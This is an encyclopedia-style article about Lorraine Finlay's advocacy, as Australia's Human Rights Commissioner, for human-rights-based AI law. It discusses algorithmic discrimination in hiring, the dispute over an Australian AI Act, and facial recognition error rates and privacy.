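# Lorraine Finlay on algorithmic discrimination, facial recognition and automated decision-making

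## Lorraine Finlay's office and the dispute over an Australian AI Act

Lorraine Finlay is a lawyer who served as Australia's Human Rights Commissioner from November 2021 to November 2026. As commissioner, she argued that artificial intelligence (AI) needs binding rules grounded in human rights wherever it helps to decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare payment, or who comes to the attention of police. The federal government proposed roughly similar rules in 2024, moved away from them in 2025, and in July 2026 announced AI legislation with a different purpose. Opponents of a new Act mostly accept that the harms are real. They argue that discrimination, privacy, consumer and employment law already covers most of them, and that Parliament should identify where that law fails before adding to it.

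### The office and its holder

The Human Rights Commissioner is a member of the Australian Human Rights Commission, an independent statutory body. According to the Commission's profile *Human Rights Commissioner*, Finlay had particular responsibility for freedoms such as speech, religion, movement and association, and led the Commission's work on technology, business, modern slavery, emergency responses and refugees.

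Finlay's job gives her mostly powers of persuasion. Under the Australian Human Rights Commission Act 1986, the Commission can inquire into practices that may breach human rights, report to the Attorney-General, advise on legislation, publish guidance and, with a court's permission, intervene in a case. It cannot fine a company or order a department to switch off a system. Discrimination complaints go to the Commission's President, who tries to broker a settlement. A complainant who then wants a binding ruling has to go to a federal court. The government was therefore free to ignore every recommendation that Finlay or the Commission made about AI.

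Finlay holds a doctorate in law from the University of Queensland. Before her appointment, she taught criminal, constitutional and international human rights law at Murdoch University for over a decade, and had earlier worked as a state prosecutor and at the High Court of Australia. She came to the Commission from a post on human trafficking with the Australian mission to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

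Finlay began a five-year term as Human Rights Commissioner on 22 November 2021, replacing Edward Santow, according to SBS's *Who is Lorraine Finlay, Australia's new Human Rights Commissioner?* That term has now ended. *Dr Lorraine Finlay to leave Human Rights Commission* (Watson, 2026) reported on 10 November that she would leave at the end of it, and named no successor. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Media centre* page listed no appointment in early December, though it displays only a few recent items.

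### Three rights and a missing statute

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of computer systems to make all or part of a decision, with or without AI. Examples include a fixed rule that cancels a payment when two numbers don't match and a machine-learning model that ranks job applicants. Three rights are at stake when such a system makes an important decision about a person.

The right to equality comes from Article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), which guarantees equal protection of the law, and from separate treaties on race, women and disability. The right to privacy comes from Article 17 of the ICCPR, which forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference". Due process, in the sense of reasons, challenge and remedy, has a less explicit basis. Article 2(3) of the ICCPR guarantees an effective remedy and Article 14 a fair hearing, but neither expressly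 requires officials to explain their decisions. In its July 2023 submission, *The Need for Human Rights-centred Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission argued that people who do not know why a system decided against them can hardly object or seek a remedy. It therefore asked for a right to reasons that the affected person can understand, and for merits review, in which a tribunal reconsiders a government decision and can replace it.

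Australia ratified the ICCPR in 1980, but nobody can enforce a treaty in an Australian court until Parliament has written it into a statute. Parliament has done this piecemeal, through four federal Acts that prohibit discrimination based on race, sex, disability and age, and through the Privacy Act 1988, which governs personal information. Victoria, Queensland and the Australian Capital Territory have general human rights statutes, but there is no federal one.

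This gap affects how Australia can write an AI law. In 2024 the government proposed to class an AI system as high-risk partly by its effect on human rights. A developer in a country with a human rights statute can look up which rights count. In its October 2024 submission, *Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024), the Commission pointed out that an Australian AI law would have to specify those rights itself, by referring expressly to domestic human rights law and international obligations. The Commission would prefer to close the gap with a national Human Rights Act, a proposal that a parliamentary committee backed in May 2024. Hugh de Kretser named the Act as a priority when he became Commission President that year, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's announcement, *Hugh de Kretser commences as Human Rights Commission President*.

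### From Santow's report to an AI Act

Finlay inherited a programme from Santow, who had run a three-year national investigation. The Commission published its results as the *Human Rights and Technology Final Report* (2021), six months before Finlay started. The report covers a national strategy, AI in government and private decisions, a new AI Safety Commissioner, and accessible technology for people with disability. According to the Australian Human Rights Commission's release *Australians deserve tech protects their rights* (2021), the report's 38 recommendations included stronger protection where the stakes are high, in policing, social security and banking.

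Several of the proposals were specific changes to the law. The law would presume a company liable for its decisions, even those made partly or entirely by a machine, unless the company rebutted that presumption. If a company could not comply with a court order to produce information because its technology was too opaque, the court could draw an adverse inference about how the decision was made. Agencies would have to complete a human rights impact assessment, a study of which rights a system affects and whether the effects are lawful and justified, before using AI for administrative decisions.

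The July 2023 submission, made in Finlay's second year, repeated most of this and went further. It called for an Artificial Intelligence Act, citing the European Union's then-draft law as one example. It recommended that the firms that design AI products be responsible for building in explanations and give buyers clear instructions for producing reasons. It also dropped the 2021 idea of leaving the future AI Safety Commissioner to handle impact-assessment tools for private firms, because AI had advanced too quickly to wait.

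The Commission set out three options, which were a new AI Act, reform of existing laws, or both. It chose both, reasoning that even modernised statutes might miss harms that fall between them. It also warned that the new Act should not duplicate existing regulation or create needless complexity for business.

The AI Safety Commissioner, which the Commission has called the AI Commissioner since 2024, is a separate proposal with four functions, none of which is a power to punish. The new office would help existing regulators build technical skill, so that a workplace or privacy regulator could examine AI in its own field. It would also monitor and investigate trends in the use of AI, especially where the risk to rights is greatest, give policy makers independent expertise, and issue guidance to agencies and companies on complying with the law. The 2021 design left open whether the office would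 stand alone or sit inside an existing body, but required independence from government and adequate public funding. By October 2024 the Commission was describing a wider role that included law reform, enforcement and public education, although its formal recommendation still referred to the 2021 model.

The Commission wavered on the AI Act itself. *Adopting AI in Australia* (May 2024), its submission to a Senate inquiry, recommended that Australia strengthen existing legislation first and then introduce AI-specific law "if necessary", which is close to what opponents of an AI Act say.

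Five months later the Commission again took a firm position, in response to a proposals paper that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources had published in September 2024. The paper proposed ten mandatory guardrails, which would be legally binding duties for those who develop or deploy high-risk AI. They covered matters such as risk management, testing, human control, and ways for people to challenge outcomes. The department offered three ways to enact them: amend existing laws field by field, pass a framework law that other statutes would follow, or pass a single AI Act. The Commission chose the AI Act for the sake of consistency. It asked for express human rights considerations in the risk-management guardrail, so that a firm whose product limits someone's rights would have to justify the limit. It also wanted a list of prohibited uses, including social scoring, sexual deepfakes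 and, until specific legislation exists, facial recognition in high-stakes decisions.

### Finlay's case in August 2025

Finlay (2025) made the argument under her own name in *Embedding human rights into AI laws is good for business*, published on 18 August 2025, just before a government roundtable on productivity. She supported an Australian AI Act that would impose mandatory guardrails on high-risk applications, ban uses with unacceptable risks, and require human oversight. She called the guardrails proposal "targeted and proportionate" because its duties would apply only where the potential for harm is greatest. She welcomed voluntary action by industry but said it could not replace enforceable rules, especially once something had gone wrong. The article does not mention the AI Commissioner.

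Finlay also wrote that the Commission had "consistently" called for a legislative framework with enforceable standards. Given the May 2024 submission, that overstates how consistent its position on AI-specific law has been.

Much of the article is addressed to business. Finlay argued that clear rules give firms the stability they need to invest, and that trust gives them an edge with consumers, investors and employees who increasingly expect ethical practice. She also argued that neglecting human rights is expensive, and gave three examples: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which the company took offline within 24 hours after it began producing offensive content; Google's photo-tagging software, which mislabelled people of colour; and a biased recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned.

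### The case for relying on existing law

The Productivity Commission, the federal government's independent adviser on economic reform, had put the opposing case earlier the same month in its interim report *Harnessing Data and Digital Technology*. The Commission estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over a decade. It asked the government to complete a review of gaps in current law and pause work on the mandatory guardrails until then. It argued that AI-specific regulation should be a last resort, for harms that existing law could not handle even if amended.

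The reasoning behind this is stronger than a general dislike of regulation. Most Australian law is technology-neutral, meaning it forbids a result whatever tool produced it. An employer that refuses to hire women breaks the Sex Discrimination Act whether a manager or an AI model rejected the applicants. A new duty that covers all AI will therefore either repeat an existing duty, making firms pay twice for compliance without making anyone safer, or fill a gap that its supporters should be able to identify. If they legislate before identifying one, the law will burden useful systems as well as harmful ones, and investors may take their money to another country.

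The Commission's own documents lend this some support. In July 2023 it observed that an employee dismissed by an AI system can already bring an unfair dismissal claim, because the Fair Work Act 2009 requires the tribunal to consider whether there was a valid reason and whether the employer notified the employee of it. An employer whose software cannot produce reasons would have difficulty defending the dismissal. Parliament could also introduce the presumption of liability and the adverse inference, perhaps the strongest remedies in the 2021 report, by changing general law without an AI Act.

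Finlay replied that new laws should complement existing ones, but that a regulatory gap analysis "must not become an excuse for inaction". She pointed to privacy reform, which she called cripplingly slow, and said the technology would have changed before anyone reached consensus. The response to the 2021 report supports her point about pace. According to the Commission, the government had not implemented most of the report's recommendations by October 2024, more than three years later.

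But slowness is an awkward argument for a large new statute, because targeted amendments have the better record on speed. The same submission conceded that an AI Act would be "neither a panacea nor a timely solution" to the most pressing problems, and cited as a model the narrow amendment Parliament had passed that year to criminalise sexual deepfakes.

A better answer to the Productivity Commission is that existing law has gaps in proof and timing, which a search for missing prohibitions will tend to overlook. Discrimination law applies to a hiring algorithm on paper, but a rejected applicant cannot see how the algorithm works, and the Commission warned in October 2024 that this may impose an "unattainable burden of proof" on anyone who sues. Existing law also mostly acts after the harm, at the request of the person harmed, who may never learn that a machine was involved. The guardrails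 in an AI Act would require the developer or deployer to test and document the system beforehand, whether or not anyone complains. That is a reason for an Act even if every harmful outcome is already unlawful. It is harder to say whether it justifies one Act for the whole economy rather than similar duties in separate employment, credit and welfare laws, and the Commission's appeal to consistency does not settle that question.

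### Is it good for business?

Finlay's three corporate examples show that careless products can embarrass their makers, but not that firms do better under stricter rules. An opponent could use the examples against her, because Microsoft and Amazon withdrew their products without an AI Act to compel them.

The July 2023 submission contains evidence against the business claim, although the Commission presented it for another purpose. In a 2020 survey by the Consumer Policy Research Centre, 76 per cent of people thought it unfair for companies to use personal information to make predictions about them, and 85 per cent thought it unfair to share that information with other companies. Yet people keep using services they know are bad for their privacy, a pattern researchers call the privacy paradox. The Commission attributed this partly to a lack of alternatives, citing the competition regulator's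 finding that consumers accept poor terms when they have no other option. If companies keep customers who distrust them, trust gives little competitive advantage in those markets.

The claim is weaker still in the settings that worry Finlay most. Firms sell screening software to employers, not to the job applicants it assesses, and a welfare recipient cannot switch to another welfare agency. Because the people at risk have no market power, the commercial case for regulation is weaker, but the case for it as a protection of rights is stronger.

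The other side's economic case is no stronger, because the A$116 billion is a forecast of what AI might contribute and does not measure how much of it guardrails would take away.

Finlay also cited the United States, where she said many states were "stepping up" while the federal government did little. She wrote that Colorado "now requires" companies to assess and mitigate risks in high-risk systems, but the state's 2024 Act had not yet taken effect, and within a fortnight of her article Colorado postponed its start from February to the end of June 2026. The Texas law took effect on 1 January 2026, but it is narrower than the "comprehensive" statute she described. It bans systems designed to manipulate people into self-harm or crime, or intended to discriminate unlawfully, and puts most of its disclosure duties on government agencies. It does not require private employers to assess the risks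 of their hiring tools. Finlay was right that Congress had refused to freeze state AI laws that summer, but in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. There is not yet much evidence from either state on whether the kind of duties debated in Australia help or hurt business.

### What became of the guardrails

The government sided with the gap analysts in its National AI Plan of December 2025, preferring voluntary guidance and targeted amendments to a single comprehensive framework, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). That left the mandatory guardrails without legislation to bring them into force. In its April 2026 response to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, the Australian Government still described AI as a matter for coordination across portfolios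 and with industry, unions and civil society.

Three months later the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, changed course. In a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026, he said Australia had to move beyond an "issue-by-issue, sector-by-sector" approach, according to ChannelNews' *Albanese Unveils ‘World-First’ AI Office With New Rules For Data Centres*. He set up an Office of AI in his department the same day and promised Australian Standards for AI, backed by legislation.

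The phrase about sectors could have come from the Commission's argument for a single Act, but the binding duties address different concerns. Under the Prime Minister of Australia's announcement *AI in Australia's interests*, large data centres will have to underwrite new power supply, pay their full share of grid connection costs, cut their demand when the grid needs it and use water efficiently. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* page adds strong copyright protections for Australian creators. These rules govern how companies build and train AI. The duties announced in July do not replace the 2024 guardrails, which dealt with how the use of AI affects people.

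Finlay (2026), in *Human Rights Belong at the Centre of Australia’s AI Future*, responded the next day. She welcomed the Office and the standards as a step forward but said the agenda was missing an important element, because human rights should be "a central and express part" of it. She wanted policy makers to ask who bears the risk of AI, who is accountable when it fails, and whether people can understand and challenge decisions about them. She also repeated the business argument in a milder form, presenting human rights as a foundation for economic success.

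The article does not mention an AI Act, mandatory guardrails, prohibited uses or an AI Commissioner. It was Finlay's last major article on the subject as Commissioner, and she asked for much less in it than in the one eleven months before. It is a short newspaper piece, and she may have judged that a government that had just promised legislation was more likely to add a principle to it than to revive a plan it had dropped.

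The government expects to introduce its legislation in early 2027, according to Dundas Lawyers' *Office of AI announced by Federal Government*, so Finlay's successor will have to take up the argument over whether human rights appear in the text.

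## Algorithmic bias and discrimination law

Finlay's account of how bias enters a tool and goes unnoticed is a reason to doubt that discrimination law works as well against software as it does against managers. If it does work as well, opponents of an AI Act are largely right about private decisions.

### Finlay's argument, with an invented example

Algorithmic bias is unfairness in the outputs of a decision tool, which may or may not be unlawful discrimination. In The Guardian's *Use of AI could worsen racism and sexism in Australia* (2025), published on 13 August, Finlay said that when bias is "built into the tools that we're using", the decisions will reflect it, and that secrecy about training data makes the bias hard to find. A year earlier, the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Thematic Report on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Racial Discrimination* (2024) had listed the usual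 sources of bias: faulty training data, the design of the tool, and the prejudices of the people who build or deploy it.

Finlay argued that human review may miss algorithmic bias because of automation bias, people's tendency to rely on a machine's output in place of their own judgement. In May 2024 she told a Senate inquiry that people perceive AI decisions as objective even though the technology can replicate human error, often at large scale, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter of the inquiry's report. In 2025 she argued that algorithmic bias and automation bias together may entrench discrimination so deeply that "we're perhaps not even aware that it's occurring".

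An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply to a company, and that 300 people in each group deserve an interview. The company's tool shortlists all 300 of those men but only 180 of the women, wrongly leaving out 120. Reviewers check every rejection but mostly trust the tool, so they restore only 12 of those women. The company interviews 300 men and 192 women, a gap of 108, and nobody has had a reason to count the results by sex.

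The argument depends heavily on that figure of 12. If the reviewers had restored 100 women, human review would have been a fairly good remedy. The Commission's 2023 and 2024 submissions offer little evidence of what recruiters do with a biased shortlist. They cite drivers who followed satellite navigation into the sea, and suggest that automation bias may have contributed to Robodebt, the government's unlawful scheme for recovering welfare debts.

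Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington tested this more directly in a 2025 experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI*, in which 528 people screened résumés. Those who worked without AI, or with recommendations that favoured no race, chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants followed them up to 90 per cent of the time. The recommendations were simulated, so the experiment can't establish the rate in a real hiring department, but it is much stronger evidence for Finlay's view than the stories about drivers.

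Finlay asked for "proper human oversight review" alongside bias testing and auditing, but reviewers who defer to the tool will do little to correct it. The Commission had accepted in July 2023 that a human in the loop was not enough, and recommended training people to scrutinise AI-informed decisions. Peter Leonard of the Law Council of Australia suggested a stricter standard to the Senate inquiry, under which reviewers would need the skills to judge the tool's reliability, and the tool would have to be shown to be at least as reliable as a human.

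### What the cases show

Amazon's recruitment tool, which both Finlay and the Commission cite, is a simple example of a model repeating past hiring patterns. Amazon trained the tool on the résumés of its software engineers, most of whom were men. The tool looked for applicants who resembled them and systematically marked down women who applied for technical jobs.

The 2019 hospital study is a subtler case, because the program's data could be accurate and still mislead. In *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that US hospitals used to select patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future costs, and hospitals treated high cost as a sign of high need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Among patients with the same risk score, the Black patients were considerably sicker. Correcting the disparity would have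 raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The Commission's July 2023 submission misdescribed this result as showing that white patients "required more medical care than black patients". Its May 2024 submission correctly explained that Black patients had to show more severe symptoms before the program recommended the same care. The program's error came from the choice to predict cost, so better cost records would not have fixed it.

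The Commission's most detailed technical work dates from Santow's term. *Using artificial intelligence to make decisions* (Lattimore, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2020), which Santow co-authored, simulates an electricity retailer that predicts which customers will be profitable and offers them competitive contracts. It presents five scenarios, each with a different source of bias, then applies corrections and measures their effect on fairness and accuracy. Because the customers are synthetic, the simulation shows how bias can arise but not how common it is in Australian business.

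The legal academic Natalie Sheard studied AI hiring systems in Australia, including HireVue, a US video-interview platform that employers used for more than a million Australian interviews in 2022. Jensz (2025) reported in *Lawyers blast government delay to AI regulation* that only 6 per cent of HireVue's training data came from Australia and New Zealand, and none of it from First Nations Australians. The transcription error rate was 12 to 22 per cent for non-native English speakers, compared with less than 10 per cent for speakers of US English. The tool therefore works from worse information about some applicants, but it is unclear from these figures how many lost a job because of it, since an employer may still shortlist someone whose answers the software transcribed incorrectly.

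### Would more Australian data help?

Labor senator Michelle Ananda-Rajah, a former doctor and AI researcher who opposes a dedicated AI Act, proposed a different remedy in August 2025. She wanted to "free" Australian data, with payment for content creators, so that developers could train models on data from people similar to those the models will serve. She gave the example of skin cancer screening, where she said AI tools have shown bias. Finlay replied that diverse data is "absolutely a good thing" but "only one part of the solution".

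The five scenarios in the 2020 paper help to show which biases the proposal could reduce.

| Source of bias | What goes wrong | Would more Australian data reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Different base rates | The groups really do differ in the outcome the tool predicts | No. It would record the difference more precisely |
| Historical bias | Past unfairness shaped the records | No. It could add Australian unfairness to the overseas kind |
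| Label bias | The recorded outcome is a poor measure for one group | Only if someone collects a better measure |
| Under-representation | The tool has seen too few people from one group | Yes, if the new data includes that group |
| Inflexible model | The model is too simple to learn that the same fact can mean different things in different groups | Not by itself. The model also has to change |

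HireVue's training data is good evidence for Ananda-Rajah's remedy, because more recordings of Australian accents should reduce transcription errors. The hospital program and policing are good evidence against relying on that remedy alone. Heavy police scrutiny of one group produces more convictions, from which a model may learn that the group's members are more likely to offend. The Commission's 2024 report on racial discrimination noted that a disproportionate number of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people were subject to an algorithm-based program that New South Wales police ended in 2023. More local arrest records would not enable a model to determine how much of that pattern came from policing.

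### Direct and indirect discrimination

Australian law prohibits two forms of discrimination. The first, direct discrimination, is treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as sex or race. An employer that sets its software to exclude women discriminates directly. Sheard told Jensz there was evidence that some employers use such software to exclude certain groups of people.

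Indirect discrimination occurs when an unreasonable rule applies to everyone but disadvantages people who share a protected characteristic. For example, the invented company's tool might deduct points for a career break. The rule would apply equally to men and women, but it would disadvantage women if they take more breaks to raise children. The company would then have to show that the rule is reasonable, and could not defend it by showing that nobody meant to exclude women.

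Deleting sex or race from the data does not remove the problem, because other facts can correlate closely enough with the missing characteristic to act as proxies for it. Postcode can be a proxy for ethnicity, for example. Lenders may have even more proxies available. The corporate regulator told the Senate inquiry that AI credit scoring can draw on social media activity and mobile phone use, and that opaque systems make the outcome difficult to challenge.

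Some unfair tools fall outside discrimination law. Dudley-Nicholson, in *An AI cop could help keep tech in check, inquiry hears*, reported union evidence that recruitment tools at Services Australia, the federal welfare agency, rated workers with a proven record as unsuitable because their applications lacked the language the algorithm searched for. That is a poor way to choose staff, but it is unlawful discrimination only if it disadvantages a protected group.

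### Why proof is difficult

The invented company rejects 808 women. Even a fair tool would have rejected 700 of them, so only 108, or about 13 per cent, lost an interview because of the bias. An individual woman cannot tell whether she is one of them. Her application may contain nothing suspicious, because the evidence of bias is that the company interviewed 30 per cent of men but only 19.2 per cent of women.

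The company has those figures and the vendor has the model. To prove indirect discrimination, she needs to identify the rule that disadvantaged her. This is manageable if the tool penalises career breaks, but much harder if it combines hundreds of details into a single score. The Sex Discrimination Act helps her somewhat by requiring the employer to prove that a disputed rule was reasonable, but only after she has identified the rule and shown its effect on women. A court can order the company to produce documents, but she first needs to suspect that a tool was involved and have enough reason to begin a case.

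Guidance can clarify existing law without solving this problem. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Guidance Resource* (2022), written with the Actuaries Institute during Finlay's term, explains how the four federal discrimination Acts apply when insurers use AI to set prices or decide whom to cover. Insurers needed this guidance because the law sometimes lets them distinguish between customers by age, sex or disability if sound actuarial data supports it, and a complex model can make it hard to tell whether a distinction is lawful. In a survey reported in Actuaries Digital's *How confident are you that your insurance pricing or underwriting models are not discriminatory?* (2022), 70 per cent of the actuaries who responded were at least moderately concerned about breaching discrimination law when using AI.

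The Actuaries Institute later told the Senate inquiry that regulators could issue guidance relatively quickly, without waiting for new legislation or court decisions. This is a sensible argument for using existing law first. But guidance mainly helps insurers that want to comply, and it does not give a customer who suspects discrimination access to the insurer's model.

### Is machine bias easier to correct?

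Anton van den Hengel, a professor of machine learning at the University of Adelaide, gave the Senate inquiry a more optimistic view. He said that humans are biased too, but "you can ask a machine how biased it is" and get a true answer. Monash University similarly argued that patterns of bias in AI are easier to identify and quicker to remedy.

The hypothetical company could rerun its tool on the same 2,000 applications with the applicants' sexes swapped, but it could not test a manager's judgement this way. Caetano and Simpson-Young, who contributed to the 2020 simulation project, observed that consistent bias also makes it easier for government or consumer groups to identify a pattern.

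The ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society was less confident. In its submission to the inquiry, it said that controlling bias at the level of output "has not yet proven effective" and that even the largest technology companies struggle with it. This is compatible with van den Hengel's point about detection, because a company may measure a bias accurately and still fail to remove it.

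Whether a tool appears fair also depends on which measure the company chooses. Lattimore and colleagues used three tests of fairness. Selection parity means the tool selects each group at the same rate. Equal opportunity means suitable people in each group have the same chance of selection. Precision parity means the people selected from each group are equally likely to be suitable. Suppose everyone the invented tool shortlists is suitable. The tool then passes precision parity, at 100 per cent for both sexes. But it fails selection parity, because it selects 30 per cent of one sex and 18 per cent of the other, and it fails equal opportunity, because it selects 100 per cent of the suitable people of one sex and 60 per cent of the other.

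The UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination has warned that discrimination by algorithm can be harder to detect than discrimination by people, and therefore harder to contest. That is surely true for a rejected applicant. Van den Hengel's argument holds for those who can run the tool and see the results, so it supports requiring companies to test their tools rather than leaving them alone.

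### Remedies for private decisions

Mandatory bias testing would help the women in the example most, because it could reveal the gap before the company rejected anyone. The law would have to specify which measures to use, or at least require companies to justify their choice. Otherwise a vendor could report precision parity and declare the tool fair.

The Commission also wants companies to notify people when AI materially contributes to a decision that affects their legal or similarly significant rights. Santow's 2021 report made this recommendation, and the July 2023 submission repeated it. Without a notice, the rejected woman may never think to ask whether the tool was biased, although the notice itself would not tell her that it was.

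The Commission wants designers to build explanations into their systems. It admitted in 2023 that this can be technically difficult and expensive, but thought industry had to overcome the cost. Finlay said at the public-sector inquiry that Dudley-Nicholson reported on that AI should not be used to make decisions it cannot give reasons for.

Simon Bush of the Australian Information Industry Association told the Senate inquiry that a firm that has invested tens of billions of dollars in a large language model should not have to make the algorithm available to everyone. That is a fair objection to publishing a model, but an applicant only needs to know what counted against her. A greater problem is that even a truthful explanation may prove nothing. An applicant who learns that a career break lowered her score can challenge that rule, but one who learns that her interview answers scored poorly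 still does not know whether men who gave similar answers scored better.

The presumption of liability and the adverse inference, both from the 2021 report, would help once a dispute reached court. The presumption would stop an employer from blaming the software, but it would not establish that the decision was discriminatory. The adverse inference could help show that, because a court could hold a company's failure to produce information against it. This would give companies a good reason to keep records and avoid tools they cannot explain, although the court would not have to draw the inference and someone would still have to sue.

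It is less clear that the company using a tool should carry the liability. Finlay told the Senate inquiry that the government needed to make clear who is liable, so that people could act to reduce the risk. Joseph Longo, then chair of the corporate regulator, favoured making the businesses that use AI liable, because they are best placed to assess its risks in their own markets. But the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to identify the risks.

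That is a serious problem for the Commission's presumption. A small employer cannot retrain a model it has licensed from a multinational, and may not have enough applicants to detect a bias at all. Making the employer liable at least gives the rejected applicant someone to sue. But the developer that caused the problem would bear the cost only if the employer had a right to recover its losses from the developer, and the law stopped developers from excluding that right in their contracts.

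## Facial recognition, privacy and unequal error

A shop that licenses facial recognition technology (FRT), like an employer that licenses a hiring model, may be unable to tell whether the product makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. Even if FRT made no mistakes, it would raise a privacy objection, because a shop has to scan everyone who comes in to recognise a few people. Since 2024 the privacy regulator and a tribunal have applied the existing Privacy Act to this practice, and their rulings are the best test so far of whether Australia needs a new law for it.

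### How face matching works

FRT compares a face image with one stored image (one-to-one) or with many (one-to-many). Grother (2026) set out the steps in *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The software finds the face in an image and aligns it. A neural network then converts the face into a template, a list of numbers representing its features. The software compares two templates and calculates a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system treats the two images as showing the same person. The system's owner chooses the threshold. A higher one produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

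One-to-one matching checks whether a person is who they claim to be, as when a phone confirms that the person holding it is its owner. One-to-many matching searches for a face in a whole database, often when the person has made no claim about their identity and may not know about the search. Searching a database also gives the software more chances to make an error. Suppose the software confuses two strangers once in every 100,000 comparisons. A shop with 100 faces on its watchlist makes 100 comparisons for each shopper, so about one shopper in 1,000 triggers a false alert. If the watchlist grows to 1,000 faces, the figure rises to about one in 100. This arithmetic does not hold for every product, because some search algorithms do more than compare faces one pair at a time.

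Suppose the shop with 100 faces on its list screens 10,000 people in a week. The system wrongly flags 10 of them and correctly flags the two who are on the list, so 10 of the guards' 12 alerts are wrong. The system makes a mistake with only 0.1 per cent of shoppers, but a guard who trusts an alert will usually confront the wrong person, because so few shoppers are on the list.

The mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. If the shoppers belong to two groups of 5,000, with false-match rates of 0.05 and 0.15 per cent, the system will wrongly flag an average of 2.5 people from the first group and 7.5 from the second. The second group accounts for three quarters of the wrong alerts, although the overall rate is still 0.1 per cent. The shop could raise the match threshold to wrongly flag fewer people in the second group, but it would then miss more of the people it is looking for.

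### How unequal are the errors?

In 2019 NIST found that most of the algorithms it tested performed differently across demographic groups. Newer figures show that the differences can still be large. Grother reported how often one recent algorithm, at a single fixed threshold, confused two different men aged 20 to 35 from the same country. The rate was about 1 in 24,000 for men born in Poland, 1 in 1,600 for men born in Vietnam and 1 in 1,550 for men born in Ghana. The last two rates are roughly 15 times the first, compared with a threefold gap in the invented shop.

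In Grother's more extreme one-to-many example, searches returned a false match for about 1 in 16 East Asian women, compared with about 1 in 1,300 East European men. The results show that a good average can hide a very poor result for one group. They come from particular algorithms and photo collections, so they do not give the error rate in an Australian shop.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page distinguishes two kinds of error with different causes. The software often fails to recognise someone because the photograph is poor, for example when the lighting is too dim for dark skin or the camera is at the wrong height for a very tall person. Better photography can fix much of this. False matches between strangers occur even with excellent photographs, and one possible cause is the under-representation of some groups in the training data. One-to-many searches can magnify the difference between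 groups if the affected group appears both on the watchlist and among the people scanned, because the software then compares many people it is prone to confuse.

Grother treats a human check as a safeguard but warns that people find it hard to compare photographs of strangers. Grother gives the examples of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, whom police wrongly arrested after face searches.

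### The Commission's three risks

The Australian Human Rights Commission's July 2023 submission named three risks from Santow's 2021 report. The first is surveillance, which reduces everyone's privacy and may deter people from joining a protest or a meeting. The second is profiling, or taking intrusive action against people because of characteristics such as race. Combining face data with other records makes this easier, because details that are harmless separately can together reveal someone's age, race or health. The third is unequal error, which matters most where the stakes are high. A false match in a police investigation can put someone in jail, which is far more serious than a phone failing to recognise its owner.

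The submission also acknowledged that FRT can do a great deal of good. According to the Commission, police in Delhi used it in 2018 to reunite nearly 3,000 missing children with their parents in four days, and the programme had reunited 10,561 children with their families after 15 months. The technology's use in India also illustrates function creep, the use of a system beyond its original purpose. In 2020, critics objected that the Indian government had used the same technology to help arrest people protesting against a citizenship law, which they said marginalised Muslims.

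Finlay (2023) had used the Delhi example under her own name less than four weeks earlier, in *Australia needs to be a world leader in ethical AI*. She mentioned the children but not the protesters. The article was a short introduction to AI in general, but the omission matters because the protesters are the reason to restrict FRT, and without them the example only supports its use.

Better accuracy would largely answer the objection about unequal error. If the invented shop's system stopped making false matches, neither group would suffer from them. But a perfectly accurate system would also be better at picking out protesters, which makes the surveillance objection stronger. Grother's talk illustrates how powerful the technology has become. He added a 2004 portrait of himself to a database of 12 million other people, then searched it with later photographs. Ten algorithms put the right portrait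 first, with a high score, even when the search photograph was ten years newer and showed his face in full profile.

### The moratorium and the Model Law

The first remedy the Commission proposed was an audit of how federal, state and territory agencies use facial recognition, because nobody knew how widespread its use was. The audit would not have covered private companies, although the same submission discussed shops and sports stadiums that used facial recognition, some without being open about it.

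The Commission also recommended legislation on facial recognition and other biometric technology. The legislation would expressly protect human rights and apply to decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, or wherever the risk to rights is high, as in policing. The Commission conceded that regulating a particular technology is generally undesirable, but pointed out that governments already do so in risky fields such as aviation and gene technology.

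The Commission gave in-principle support to a Model Law from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Australia needs dedicated facial recognition technology law* credits the Model Law to Nicholas Davis, Lauren Perry and Santow. Anyone developing or deploying FRT would first have to complete an impact assessment and rate the use as base-level, elevated or high risk. The rating would depend on where the system operates, what it does, how well it performs, whether it contributes to a significant decision, and whether people can freely refuse. Duties would increase with the risk. The law would prohibit high-risk uses, with exceptions for police and security agencies under extra conditions, for research, and for uses the regulator authorises. Unlocking a phone would rate low. A shop that checks every customer's face against a watchlist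 would rate much higher, because customers cannot easily refuse and a match may lead to their removal.

Until such legislation exists, the Commission wants a moratorium. It first called for one in December 2019 and repeated the call in Santow's 2021 report, according to iTnews' *Human Rights Commission calls for temporary ban on 'high-risk' govt facial recognition*. The 2023 submission kept the proposal and made clear that it covers only decisions affecting legal or similarly significant rights. In October 2024 the Commission said the moratorium was "still needed". Scholars frequently demand an outright prohibition, according to *Principled Regulation of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), and the moratorium is milder than that. Its wording also leaves some doubt about whether it covers shops, because being asked to leave a hardware store may not count as an effect similar to a legal one.

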